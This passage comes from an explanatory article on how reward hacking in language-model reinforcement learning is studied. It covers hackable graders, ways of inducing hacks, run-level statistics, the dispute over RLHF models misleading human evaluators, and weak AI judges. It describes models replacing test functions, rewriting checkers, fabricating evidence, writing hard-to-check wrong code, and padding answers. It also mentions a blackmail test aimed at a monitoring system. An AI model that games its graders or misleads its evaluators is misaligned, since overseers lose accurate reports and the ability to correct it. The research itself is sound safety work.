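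To test whether the hacks in the finetuning data caused the hacking, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the whole procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's hack rate stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of puzzles honestly. Both versions had the same hackable grader and nearly the same finetuning data, so comparing them is a strong test of the removed examples' effect.

They also finetuned three small models on sets containing 5%, 10% or 20% hacks, keeping each set at 2,000 examples by replacing honest solutions with hacks. Hacking began later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% in all three cases. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both levelled off at 45% to 52%.

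Khalifa and colleagues attribute the effect to the ratio of hacks to honest solutions. Because the dataset size was fixed, the total amount of data can't explain the effect, but the number of hacks could, since it rose along with the ratio. Comparing the two experiments gives some support for the ratio, because Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000 examples than after seeing nearly 200 among 15,599.

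In one case, a model hacked less with contaminated demonstrations than with none. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached a hack rate of about 60% with no demonstrations, compared with 19% when 5% of the demonstrations were hacks. The other 95% were honest solutions, which may have made the model good enough at the puzzles to weaken the exploit's advantage.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, had more trouble. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The exploits range from adding a certain string as a comment to altering the inputs from which the grader computes the expected answers. Each exploit has its own hackable grader, and there is also a secure grader. The problem descriptions include specifications, logs or error messages that contain clues to the exploit.

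The group trained mainly Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried single attempts, several attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. Unless the prompt explicitly told the models to look for hacks, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the hackable and secure graders' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the training reward. This gap overstated the hacking, because some of it came from genuine attempts that were faulty but passed weak tests.

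EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. Its finetuning experiments supported this, and it switched to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which learned to hack more easily. But a smaller Qwen3 model learned to hack in every run of *Steering RL Training*, so the model family cannot be the whole explanation. In that paper, one exploit worked on every problem, so every rewarded hack reinforced the same behavior. EleutherAI's setup had 26 kinds of exploit, so the rewards were spread across many behaviors. This difference could explain much of the contrast, although nobody has tested it directly.

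### Five ways to start the hacking

Researchers can wait for the model to find the exploit or help it do so. Help usually changes the model or its prompts in addition to its chance of hacking, so both arms must receive it. Otherwise, a gap between the arms would reflect both the loophole and the help.

**Unaided discovery** is the most realistic option, because the model gets no hint that the loophole exists. It takes computing time and may fail, as it did for six of the eight models in Countdown-Code. Researchers can make discovery more likely with harder problems or more rollouts, but both also affect how much the model learns about solving the problems honestly, so the robust arm needs the same problems and number of rollouts.

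**Hints in the prompt** take little effort to add and work quickly. Jose and Stastny described the exploits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task, and the runs that learned to hack were doing so in nearly every answer by the end of 24 training steps. Hints make the setup less realistic, because developers who knew about a loophole would normally close it, not describe it to the model. A model that follows a hint may also be doing what it thinks the user wants. If both arms receive the hint, it is false in the robust arm, where the models can try the exploit and learn that it earns nothing.

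Before reinforcement learning, researchers can finetune the model on **synthetic documents**, which are invented articles or reports that mention the exploits. The training prompts can then stay neutral. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used both documents and hints with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Jose and Stastny kept the hints and added roughly 56,000 documents they had written, which presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. With the documents, nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps.

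Real training data contain discussions of reward hacking, but these are less concentrated and less uniform in their message. The documents can also change behaviour before any reinforcement learning. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, they increased harmful behaviour in one test, where a model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. If only the models in the hackable arm had seen the documents, that increase would have looked like an effect of the exploit. Jose and Stastny avoided this by also showing the documents to models that they then trained in the patched environment.

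**Contaminated demonstrations** can be fairly realistic. Developers often finetune one model on another's solutions and keep whatever passes the tests, which is how the hacks entered Khalifa and colleagues' data. Lyu and colleagues instead inserted fixed phrases, which let them control the amount of contamination precisely but made the data less realistic.

Demonstrations also tend to teach a particular technique. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found hacking unaided and cheated only by changing the puzzle. The finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checking function in almost all of its hacks. This matters for transfer because a model that has copied a technique may be less likely to look for others than one that found its own.

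Both arms should start from the same finetuned model, since even a small change to the demonstrations can have several effects. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports that GRPO runs from two different finetuning mixtures both ended almost entirely in hacking. It cautions that changing the mixture alters both how often the model hacks at the start and how it responds to later updates. Khalifa and colleagues' filtered comparison removed the contaminated examples but left the loophole open, so it measured the effect of the examples. Measuring the loophole's effect would require closing it while keeping the examples.

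A run can **start with easier environments**, where the loopholes are easy to find, and then move to harder ones. Starting with problems that are easy to solve would tend to discourage hacking. EleutherAI's collection would suit this approach, and the group planned to study how much removing the easy exploits suppresses hacking on the rest. Yudelson and Ivanov used a diverse mix of hackable environments in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

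A sequence like this is plausible, because developers' training environments vary in quality. But the model has been rewarded for cheating many times before it reaches the later tasks, so its behaviour there doesn't show what those tasks alone would have taught it. The easy loopholes also can't be used later as held-out loopholes. The robust arm needs the same easy tasks in the same order, with their loopholes closed, because if both arms learned to hack in the easy stage, the comparison would measure only what the later stage added.

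Hints, documents or demonstrations make the model in the robust arm more likely to attempt the exploit at first, and honest grading then trains it not to. Its final hack rate may therefore be lower than that of a model that received the same help but no reinforcement learning. Testing the model after the help but before reinforcement learning shows how much of the final gap between the arms comes from the hackable arm learning to hack and how much from the robust arm learning not to.

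## Comparing the two arms fairly

After training, researchers have a few models from each arm and can draw thousands of test answers from each. Their conclusion depends on what they count as one observation, which runs they include, and what the graders changed besides exploitation.

### Why the run is the unit

A claim about how a hackable grader affects a model is partly a claim about what would happen if the training were repeated with a new random seed. All the answers from one trained model share the same parameters and training history, so collecting another thousand gives a more precise description of that model but doesn't show whether a new seed would lead to the same result.

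Runs can differ a lot even within one condition. *Steering RL Training* included a condition that penalised hacks using a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time. One of the three runs learned to hack anyway, and the average hack rate was 15%. Suppose the three rates were 0%, 0% and 45%, which would give that average. Each run's model answered 113 problems ten times, for 3,390 answers in total. The standard error of the average would be about 0.6 percentage points if we treated all the answers as independent, but 15 points if we treated each run as one observation.

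For *k* runs with *n* test answers each,

(standard error)² = *s*²/*k* + *w*²/(*kn*)

where *s* is the spread between runs and *w* is the spread of answers within a run. More test answers shrink only the second term.

An exact permutation test works with one score per run. Suppose four runs in the hackable arm have held-out hack rates of 31%, 36%, 40% and 52%, and five in the robust arm have 12%, 18%, 20%, 25% and 29% (invented numbers). If the grader made no difference, any four of the nine scores could equally well have belonged to the hackable arm. There are

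9! / (4! × 5!) = 126

ways to choose those four. Only the actual split puts the hackable arm's average so far above the robust arm's, so *p* = 1/126, or about 0.008. If the highest robust run had scored 33% instead of 29%, one other split would have given a larger gap, and *p* would be 2/126, or 0.016.

The group sizes come from Jose and Stastny, who compared four runs that began with synthetic documents and five that did not. The two groups' misalignment scores did not overlap, and the test gave a *p*-value of 0.008, the smallest it could give. Both groups had learned to hack, so this result concerns the effect of the documents, not the grader. The error bars in their main chart pool test samples across runs, which can understate the variation between runs, so they added the run-level test.

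| Runs per arm | Possible splits | Smallest one-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 10 and 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 |

A two-sided test also counts equally large gaps in the opposite direction, which doubles the smallest value to 0.10 for three runs against three.

*Steering RL Training* has only three runs per condition, too few for this test to show significance at the 0.01 level, but it reports differences at that level by using problems as the unit. For each test problem, the researchers averaged 30 scores per condition, ten from each of three seeds, and then ran a paired t-test across the problems. A significant result supports the claim that these particular trained models would also differ on other problems of the same kind, but not that three new runs per condition would differ in the same way.

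This matters a great deal for a difference of a few points in accuracy, but hardly at all for the main result, because the two arms' hack rates were far apart and every run with the loophole and no countermeasure learned to hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a later paper from the same group, uses ten seeds per condition, keeps an arm without the loophole, and counts how many runs end in hacking.

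A large *p*-value does not show that the arms are equal, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Zhang therefore decided in advance to treat a loss of less than 1.5 points on held-out exercises as negligible. With five seeds per arm, the 95% upper bound on the loss from the short tests was 0.75 points, so the data support a claim of little or no harm. Zhang also repeated the experiment with two other model families, since extra seeds of one model cannot show how a different model would respond.

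### Comparing runs by the grader they were assigned

Some runs in the hackable arm may never learn the exploit. Leaving them out, or comparing the runs that hacked with those that didn't, can bias the results, because the experimenters chose each run's grader but not which runs would learn the hack. Whatever helped a run find the exploit may also have affected its behaviour on other tests. Jose and Stastny plot the runs that learned to hack separately from those that didn't, and misalignment rises only in the runs that did. The plot helps show whether hacking and misalignment increase at the same time, but it is weaker evidence that one caused the other.

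Here is an invented example with six seeds, each used once in each arm. On seeds 1 to 3, the model happens to develop a habit of tinkering with files early in training, before it has earned any reward from a hack. The habit helps it find both the training loophole and the held-out one.

| Seed | Learned the training exploit in the hackable arm? | Held-out hack rate, hackable arm | Held-out hack rate, robust arm |
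|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 29% | 31% |
| 2 | Yes | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | Yes | 28% | 29% |
| 4 | No | 9% | 8% |
| 5 | No | 11% | 12% |
| 6 | No | 10% | 10% |
| Average | | 20% | 20% |

Both arms average 20% on the held-out loophole when runs are compared by assigned grader. This is the correct result here, because the training loophole had no effect on the held-out test. Within the hackable arm, the runs that learned the exploit average 30% and the three that didn't average 10%, so comparing only these groups would wrongly suggest that learning one exploit triples the use of another. Dropping those three runs would also mislead, because it would leave 30% in the hackable arm against 20% in the robust arm.

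Medical researchers follow the same rule when they analyse patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it. The rule has a cost. If learning the exploit really raised the held-out hack rate by 20 points, but only half the runs learned it, the gap between the arms would be about 10 points. An experimenter can estimate the effect of learning the exploit as

(*H* − *R*) / share of hackable runs that learned it

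where *H* and *R* are the averages of the complete arms. This works only if no robust run learned the exploit and the hackable grader had no effect on runs that didn't learn it. With a handful of runs the estimate is also very noisy. It is better to choose a setup in which nearly every hackable run learns to hack, and to define "learned to hack" before looking at the other tests. *Steering RL Training* counts a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers in a training step.

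### What an exact verifier reveals about the gap

Comparing the arms by assigned grader removes this selection problem, but the difference between them still combines all the effects of the grader. Arunkumar and colleagues could examine more of these effects than most researchers can, because in their access-control experiment an exact verifier scored every rollout, even when a degraded verifier supplied the training reward.

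Every run began with the same finetuned version of Qwen3-4B and trained for 150 steps, with eight rollouts per step. The true reward depended on precision *P*, the share of the features cited in an explanation that really mattered, and recall *Q*, how much of a sufficient reason the explanation covered. The exact verifier combined them as

2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*)

and subtracted penalties for excessive length or the wrong verdict. Two control runs trained on this exact reward and averaged 0.871 on 96 held-out cases. The cost of a degraded verifier is 0.871 minus the true reward its model reached.

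| Verifier used in training | Cost in true reward, by run | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that the cited features are sufficient, ignores extra ones | 0.204, 0.232 | Padding |
| Checks recall only | 0.179 | Padding |
| Checks the verdict only | 0.158 | Too little training signal |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.051 | Diluted signal |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.193, 0.223 | Diluted signal |
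| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.230 | Diluted signal |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | −0.003, 0.031 | Little or no harm |
| Cannot tell related features apart | 0.027, 0.065 | Little or no harm |
| Has an AI judge identify the cited features | 0.006 | Little or no harm |

We cannot tell whether a model cheated from the amount of damage alone. Random misreading at 15% did about as much damage as the padding exploit, although it gave the model nothing to exploit. The number of features cited distinguished the two. It rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the two runs that trained on sufficiency, while both control runs ended below 4.

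The smaller performance drops are hard to interpret because the two control runs ended 0.067 apart, which is more than the drop from 5% misreading or from confusing related features. Arunkumar and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.02, but these measure variation across the held-out cases, not across seeds. Even the sufficiency comparison has only two runs on each side, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/6.

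Their replication on different software gives better evidence. It covered two models and several training setups, and the sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten comparisons. But the harm ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. Adapter size, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the difference. The padding exploit therefore seems to do harm fairly reliably, but the amount of harm in one experiment is a poor predictor of the amount in another.

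Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula to the original runs:

cost ≈ *β* × *s* × *u*

Here *s* is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and *u* is the share of training steps that provide any learning signal. The slope *β* was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. In the replication, the slopes fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Overrating was again more harmful, but the formula cannot predict the amount of harm in a new setup.

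### Other differences between the arms

**Reward earned.** The hackable arm usually earns more reward. In the sufficiency runs, training reward ended at 1.000 and 0.988, compared with 0.932 and 0.887 in the controls. GRPO subtracts each group's average, so higher reward does not by itself produce larger updates, but the arms still have different reward histories. One remedy is to compare checkpoints at which both arms earn the same reward. This does not equalise their skill because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out, the reward is the same whether the accepted answers are correct or hacks. Another remedy is to add a robust arm with easier problems, where honest answers also earn high rewards. Because its tasks are different, this arm can supplement the ordinary robust arm but not replace it.

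Two arms trained for the same number of steps can learn different amounts, because a step teaches the model nothing when all its rollouts earn the same reward. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, all eight rollouts earned the same reward in 11 and 24 of the 150 steps in the control runs, and in 68 and 51 in the sufficiency runs. Jose and Stastny describe the same effect when a model hacks nearly every time. The model's updates almost stop, and in the runs with synthetic documents, misalignment stayed flat from then on. Experimenters can count the groups of rollouts with unequal rewards and compare checkpoints with similar counts, or train the robust arm for longer.

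Researchers also need to check that the control trained properly. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' exact-reward runs, which used an early version of their training settings, collapsed to a true reward of 0.401. Compared with that run, almost any degraded verifier would have looked harmless. A ready-made GRPO library they tried left the model's parameters unchanged.

**Task skill.** A model that spent its training replacing tests may have learned less programming than the model trained with a robust grader. On a held-out loophole, it may then hack more because it can solve fewer tasks honestly, or hack less because it lacks the skill to find the loophole. Researchers should measure both arms' accuracy with all known loopholes closed. They can also add an earlier checkpoint from the robust arm whose accuracy matches the hackable arm's. On tasks that no honest answer can pass, such as those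 in ImpossibleBench, neither arm can succeed honestly, but the arms may still differ in their ability to find an exploit.

Exploits can change how answers look, and an AI judge in a later test may react to the change. Length does not always reveal an exploit. Explanations in the sufficiency runs shrank from 65 to 57 words and from 68 to 58, much as they did in the controls. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested one of these models on real access policies, it still cited nearly every feature. Its combined score for precision and recall was 0.779, the highest of any model they tested, because extra citations lowered the score only slightly on those policies. It clearly stood out only in recall, which was 0.965 compared with 0.800 for the untrained model. Its precision was similar, at 0.702 compared with 0.717. Where an exploit produces a visible habit, researchers can add an arm that rewards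 the habit without the cheating. For the exploit that replaces the test function, this arm could give a small bonus for writing a genuine test function while the original tests still decide whether the solution passes.

The grader influences reward, updates and skill, so matching checkpoints on any of them can bring back the selection problem from the invented example. Matched comparisons can help explain a gap between the complete arms, but they shouldn't replace the comparison of the complete arms.

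### When penalised models beat the robust arm

*Steering RL Training* includes a result that makes its robust arm harder to interpret. Two other conditions left the loophole open but used a perfect hack detector. One removed the reward for passing from flagged answers, and the other discarded flagged answers before the update. Models trained under either condition solved more loophole-free test problems than the robust arm's models (*p* < 0.01 across problems). Hacking stayed at about 0% with the penalty and reached 0.9% with discarding.

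The result is odd because the penalty and the robust grader give almost the same rewards. One exception is a correct solution that includes its own faulty test function. With the loophole open, the grader calls that function, so the solution can fail and lose the reward it would have earned under the original tests. This might teach a model to write better tests or to leave them out, but the researchers do not report how often these cases occurred.

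They offer two possible explanations. Models in the robust arm may also be trying to replace a test function, which would be hard to detect because they could give the replacement any name. Or hacking may go together with poor reasoning, so that discouraging hacking also improves reasoning. The second explanation doesn't easily account for the gap by itself, since the robust grader doesn't reward hacks either.

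The prompt is another possible explanation. Only the penalised models had the sentence about run_tests() in their prompts, and it may have led them to think more about passing tests. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only three runs per condition and the *p*-value covers variation between problems, not between runs.

Khalifa and colleagues found that penalising detected hacks let honest performance recover and keep improving in Countdown-Code. They had no robust arm, so their experiment cannot show whether the penalised models would have outperformed models trained with a robust grader.

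None of this undermines the finding that the loophole caused the hacking, but it means that the robust arm's accuracy is not the most that honest training can achieve. If the researchers had used only that arm to calculate how much hacking reduced skill, they might have underestimated the loss. A difference in wording, or unnoticed tampering in the robust arm, could also account for much of a small gap in subtler measures such as held-out hack rates.

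An additional arm could test the wording by keeping the sentence about run_tests() but protecting the original function, so that replacing it has no effect. If models in this arm did as well as the penalised ones, the sentence would be the likely cause. If they did no better than the existing robust arm, the cause would more likely be the penalty or how the grader treats the models' own tests. Either conclusion would need more than three runs per arm.

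### Checklist for a published comparison

- Did the researchers train a robust arm, and did it have the same starting model, tasks, prompts and number of steps?
- How many runs does each arm have, and do the researchers show each run's score?
- Does the *p*-value or error bar describe variation between runs, or only between problems or answers?
- Did they keep every run in its assigned arm, including those that never learned to hack?
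- Did the robust arm improve at the task, and how many of its updates carried a learning signal?
- Do they measure the exploit directly, as well as overall performance?
- If they report no difference, did they decide beforehand how large a difference would matter?

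## When the grader is a person or an AI judge

The loophole in *Steering RL Training* was in a single function, and once it was closed, the model gained nothing by replacing the tests. When a person approves a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, there is no single flaw for an experimenter to fix. For many tasks, such as giving medical advice or interpreting a long text, no program can check the result, so developers rely on human ratings, a reward model that predicts those ratings, or an AI judge. Experimenters can easily find a hackable grader of this kind, but not an otherwise identical robust one.

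### Why judgement is hard to make robust

A judge has to decide whether an answer is correct using only what it can see. Detail, quotations, a confident tone and tidy reasoning often accompany correct answers, so they are reasonable clues, but they stop being reliable once training rewards a model for producing them. To depend less on such clues, a judge needs more time, information or expertise for every rollout. Spending ten minutes on each of the 51,200 rollouts in one run of *Steering RL Training* would take a person more than 8,500 hours.

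Extra time doesn't help if the evaluator can't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a model that gives a pleasing answer and, without the evaluator seeing, changes a file to make the answer appear true. The evaluator rewards the model, so reinforcement learning makes this behaviour more common.

A stronger judge can serve as the control, but it also makes mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead used tasks whose correct answers had already been established at some expense.

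### Three rewards and two tasks

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings, train a reward model to imitate them, and then train a language model to score well on the reward model. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is the true reward, which in their study is whether the output is correct. The human reward is the judgment of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic proxy for that judgment. They wanted to know whether a model trained on the proxy would also get better ratings from real people without being correct more often.

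For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The oracle reward was 1 if the model chose the answer that a group of three to five people had settled on without a time limit. They trained with two reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated people's verdicts on answers with arguments. The other was general and imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models.

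For programming they used APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 tests each, and the oracle reward required a program to pass them all. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they used a short test suite as the hackable grader in place of human ratings. People in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

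The models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, were small even for 2024. After finetuning them on example answers, Wen and colleagues trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. Like GRPO, PPO makes rollouts more likely when their reward is higher than expected, and it limits how far each update can move the model. PPO estimates the expected reward with a second trained network, while GRPO uses a group average.

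The evaluators were 35 experienced readers for question answering and 10 students with Python experience for programming. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dropped those who did poorly or carelessly in a practice phase. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the models' outputs on 250 questions, from before and after PPO. They didn't know which model had written each output, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

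| | Question answering, task-specific reward model | Question answering, general reward model | Programming, two simplest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives: wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
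| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| *p*-value across evaluators | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. Before the model was trained, readers were wrong about two answers in five, which is not much better than guessing. After training with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more than half the time, so the arguments were steering them towards wrong answers. Readers and programmers tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

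Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. The earlier version sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

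The *p*-values account for variation between evaluators, not between training runs, and Wen and colleagues report only one trained model for each reward. The false-positive rates also come from fairly few questions, because they were computed only where both versions of the model were wrong, and the sampling plan limits those cases to about a hundred per comparison.

### The control with an oracle reward

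The table compares each trained model with its own starting point, so PPO itself could in principle have caused the changes. An appendix reports a control for this, in which Wen and colleagues trained models with the oracle reward. Models earned this reward by choosing the right answer in question answering and by passing every test in programming. The evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

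This time correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. False positives increased far less than they had with the training rewards. So PPO on these tasks is not enough on its own to make a model's mistakes more convincing, and the effect depends a good deal on what is rewarded. The rise in correctness is also some evidence that the training code worked, so the flat correctness in the main runs probably wasn't caused by a simple malfunction.

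It is harder to tell which property of the training reward caused the harm. In question answering, the oracle reward ignored the argument, so training gave the model no reason to improve it. According to Wen and colleagues, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as not approving. A weak argument makes people less likely to approve any answer, right or wrong. The difference between the two arms therefore combines the effect of the reward model's mistakes with the effect of rewarding arguments at all. Even an accurate grader that rewarded good arguments might make the model's remaining mistakes more persuasive. An additional arm that rewarded a convincing argument only when the chosen answer was correct would help to separate the two effects.

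The programming control is cleaner. Both graders judged programs only by running tests, and they differed only in how many tests they ran, which comes close to the ideal of the same grader with its loophole closed. After training with the full set of tests, evaluators judging the model's programs were more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence better predicted whether the code was right. This supports the view that the two-test reward caused the rise in false positives, although one run per arm on a smaller sample isn't enough to confirm it.

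### What the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the study's main claim, having first tried to build on its code. They found that neither reward model for question answering received the passage. Both received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

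The language model was also missing information, because the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged the shortened version insufficient to answer 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. When they ran the original setup, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The finetuned starting model that came with the code already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

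They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, and used new prompts that asked the model to reason before answering. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the missing and shortened stories.

| Setup | Accuracy before PPO | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | about 52% | about 50% |
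| New model and prompts, stories still missing or shortened | not reported | little better than chance |
| New model and prompts, full stories | 49% | 72% |

Access to the story clearly accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but not for the disappearance of reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define here as a rising training reward with falling accuracy. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but in the second row accuracy no longer fell even though that information was still missing. The cause of that improvement must be the new language model, the new prompts or chance, and they did not test these separately. The new prompts described a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. If the reward model could see those marks, made-up quotations would have been less useful.

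The second row also doesn't show that people would be safe from that model. Wen and colleagues' concern is that approval rises while correctness stays the same, so accuracy need not fall. Only human evaluators could show whether this happened again, and the re-analysis had none. It also didn't test the task-specific reward model, for lack of computing power.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the re-analysis that they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that shortening inputs is common in popular training software. They also pointed out that they never rewarded or demonstrated deception, and they called the study a model organism, meaning a model that researchers give a flaw so they can study it. Their paper, however, presents the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with experiments whose rewards are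 designed to be hacked. It doesn't mention that the reward models lacked the passage. In a comment on another copy of the post, a reader objected that papers citing the study had taken its setup to be natural.

The critics have the better case on realism, because a grader without the passage can't look up a quotation, as a person with three minutes and the passage can. The study still has value as a controlled experiment, since it used a grader that could not check facts and measured the effect on people who could, at least partly. The oracle run also complicates the critics' argument that a model with such short stories could not learn to be right. If that run used the same stories, correctness rose anyway, perhaps because the model learned from the minority of questions that were still answerable or from clues in the wording of the answers.

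The programming result is more credible. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have favoured dense code, which is harder to read. They did not retrain the model to check, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The oracle run is evidence against this explanation if it had the same limits, because evaluators became better at judging that model's programs.

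### Time limits and model size

The evaluators had three minutes, and reading a whole QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. That is another objection, but the time limit can't by itself explain the rise in false positives, because it was the same for the models before and after training and for those trained with the oracle reward.

The ten-minute limit may have made the rise larger. Tangled code takes longer to check, and the programmers used more than nine minutes on average, so many of them must have been close to the limit. With an hour each, they might have caught most of the errors in both models' programs, but nobody has tested this. The percentages therefore describe hurried evaluation, which is common in practice. Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced ratings often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on a comparison.

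Model size has a less predictable effect. A more capable model can earn more of its reward honestly, which limited hacking in earlier experiments, but it can also write more persuasive mistakes. The successful rerun with Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with ability reducing hacking, but its prompts were also different. Nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a larger model. With AI judges, the evidence extends to models of 32 billion parameters.

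### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a comparison in which only the judge changed. Each medical or scientific question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions when to see a doctor". An AI judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and in these data the reward came to

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

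The researchers, at Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of the two subjects. All four runs used identical GRPO settings. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that took no part in training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the measure leaves out cases where the panel was divided.

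| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, as a share of all criteria | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrong share of new credits during training | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. The share of wrong credits also rose, perhaps because the model collected more false credits or found fewer genuine improvements to make. By the end, most of what the weak judge rewarded was not real progress in the panel's view. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together.

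Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge reached a score of 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

A small difference between judges on a fixed set of answers can become a large one in training. The researchers measured how closely each judge agreed with human experts on answers written by other models. The strong judge scored about 80 out of 100 in both medicine and science, while the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

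The panel members scored between 79 and 81 on the same comparison, no better than the strong training judge. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The three panel members could also miss some of the same errors as both training judges, in which case the true number of wrong credits would be higher.

The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but they still exploited the weak judge. The wrong share of new credits again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, much as it had with the smallest model. The researchers did not train the larger models with the strong judge, so these repeats can't show whether its advantage grows or shrinks with model size. They also ran each configuration with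 only one seed.

### What a stronger judge left in place

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger judge, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. Across 53,447 wrong credits, 36.0% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 34.6% to answers that left the required point unstated, and 29.4% to answers that were merely on a related topic. These proportions hardly changed during training.

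*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with much smaller judges. It compares finetuned 1.7-billion-parameter judges that reason before giving a score with ones that don't. Models trained with either kind eventually earned very high rewards from their own judge, but their scores from a much larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, declined. The models trained with non-reasoning judges fell to a very low score, while those trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and declined less.

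Even a perfect judge would have to apply an imperfect rubric. In the rubric experiment, about 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that check for errors or unwanted material. A model can raise its score by adding material, and the average medical answer became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one.

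To see whether the longer answers were better, the researchers asked the panel to compare the strong-judge medical model with the untrained model, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

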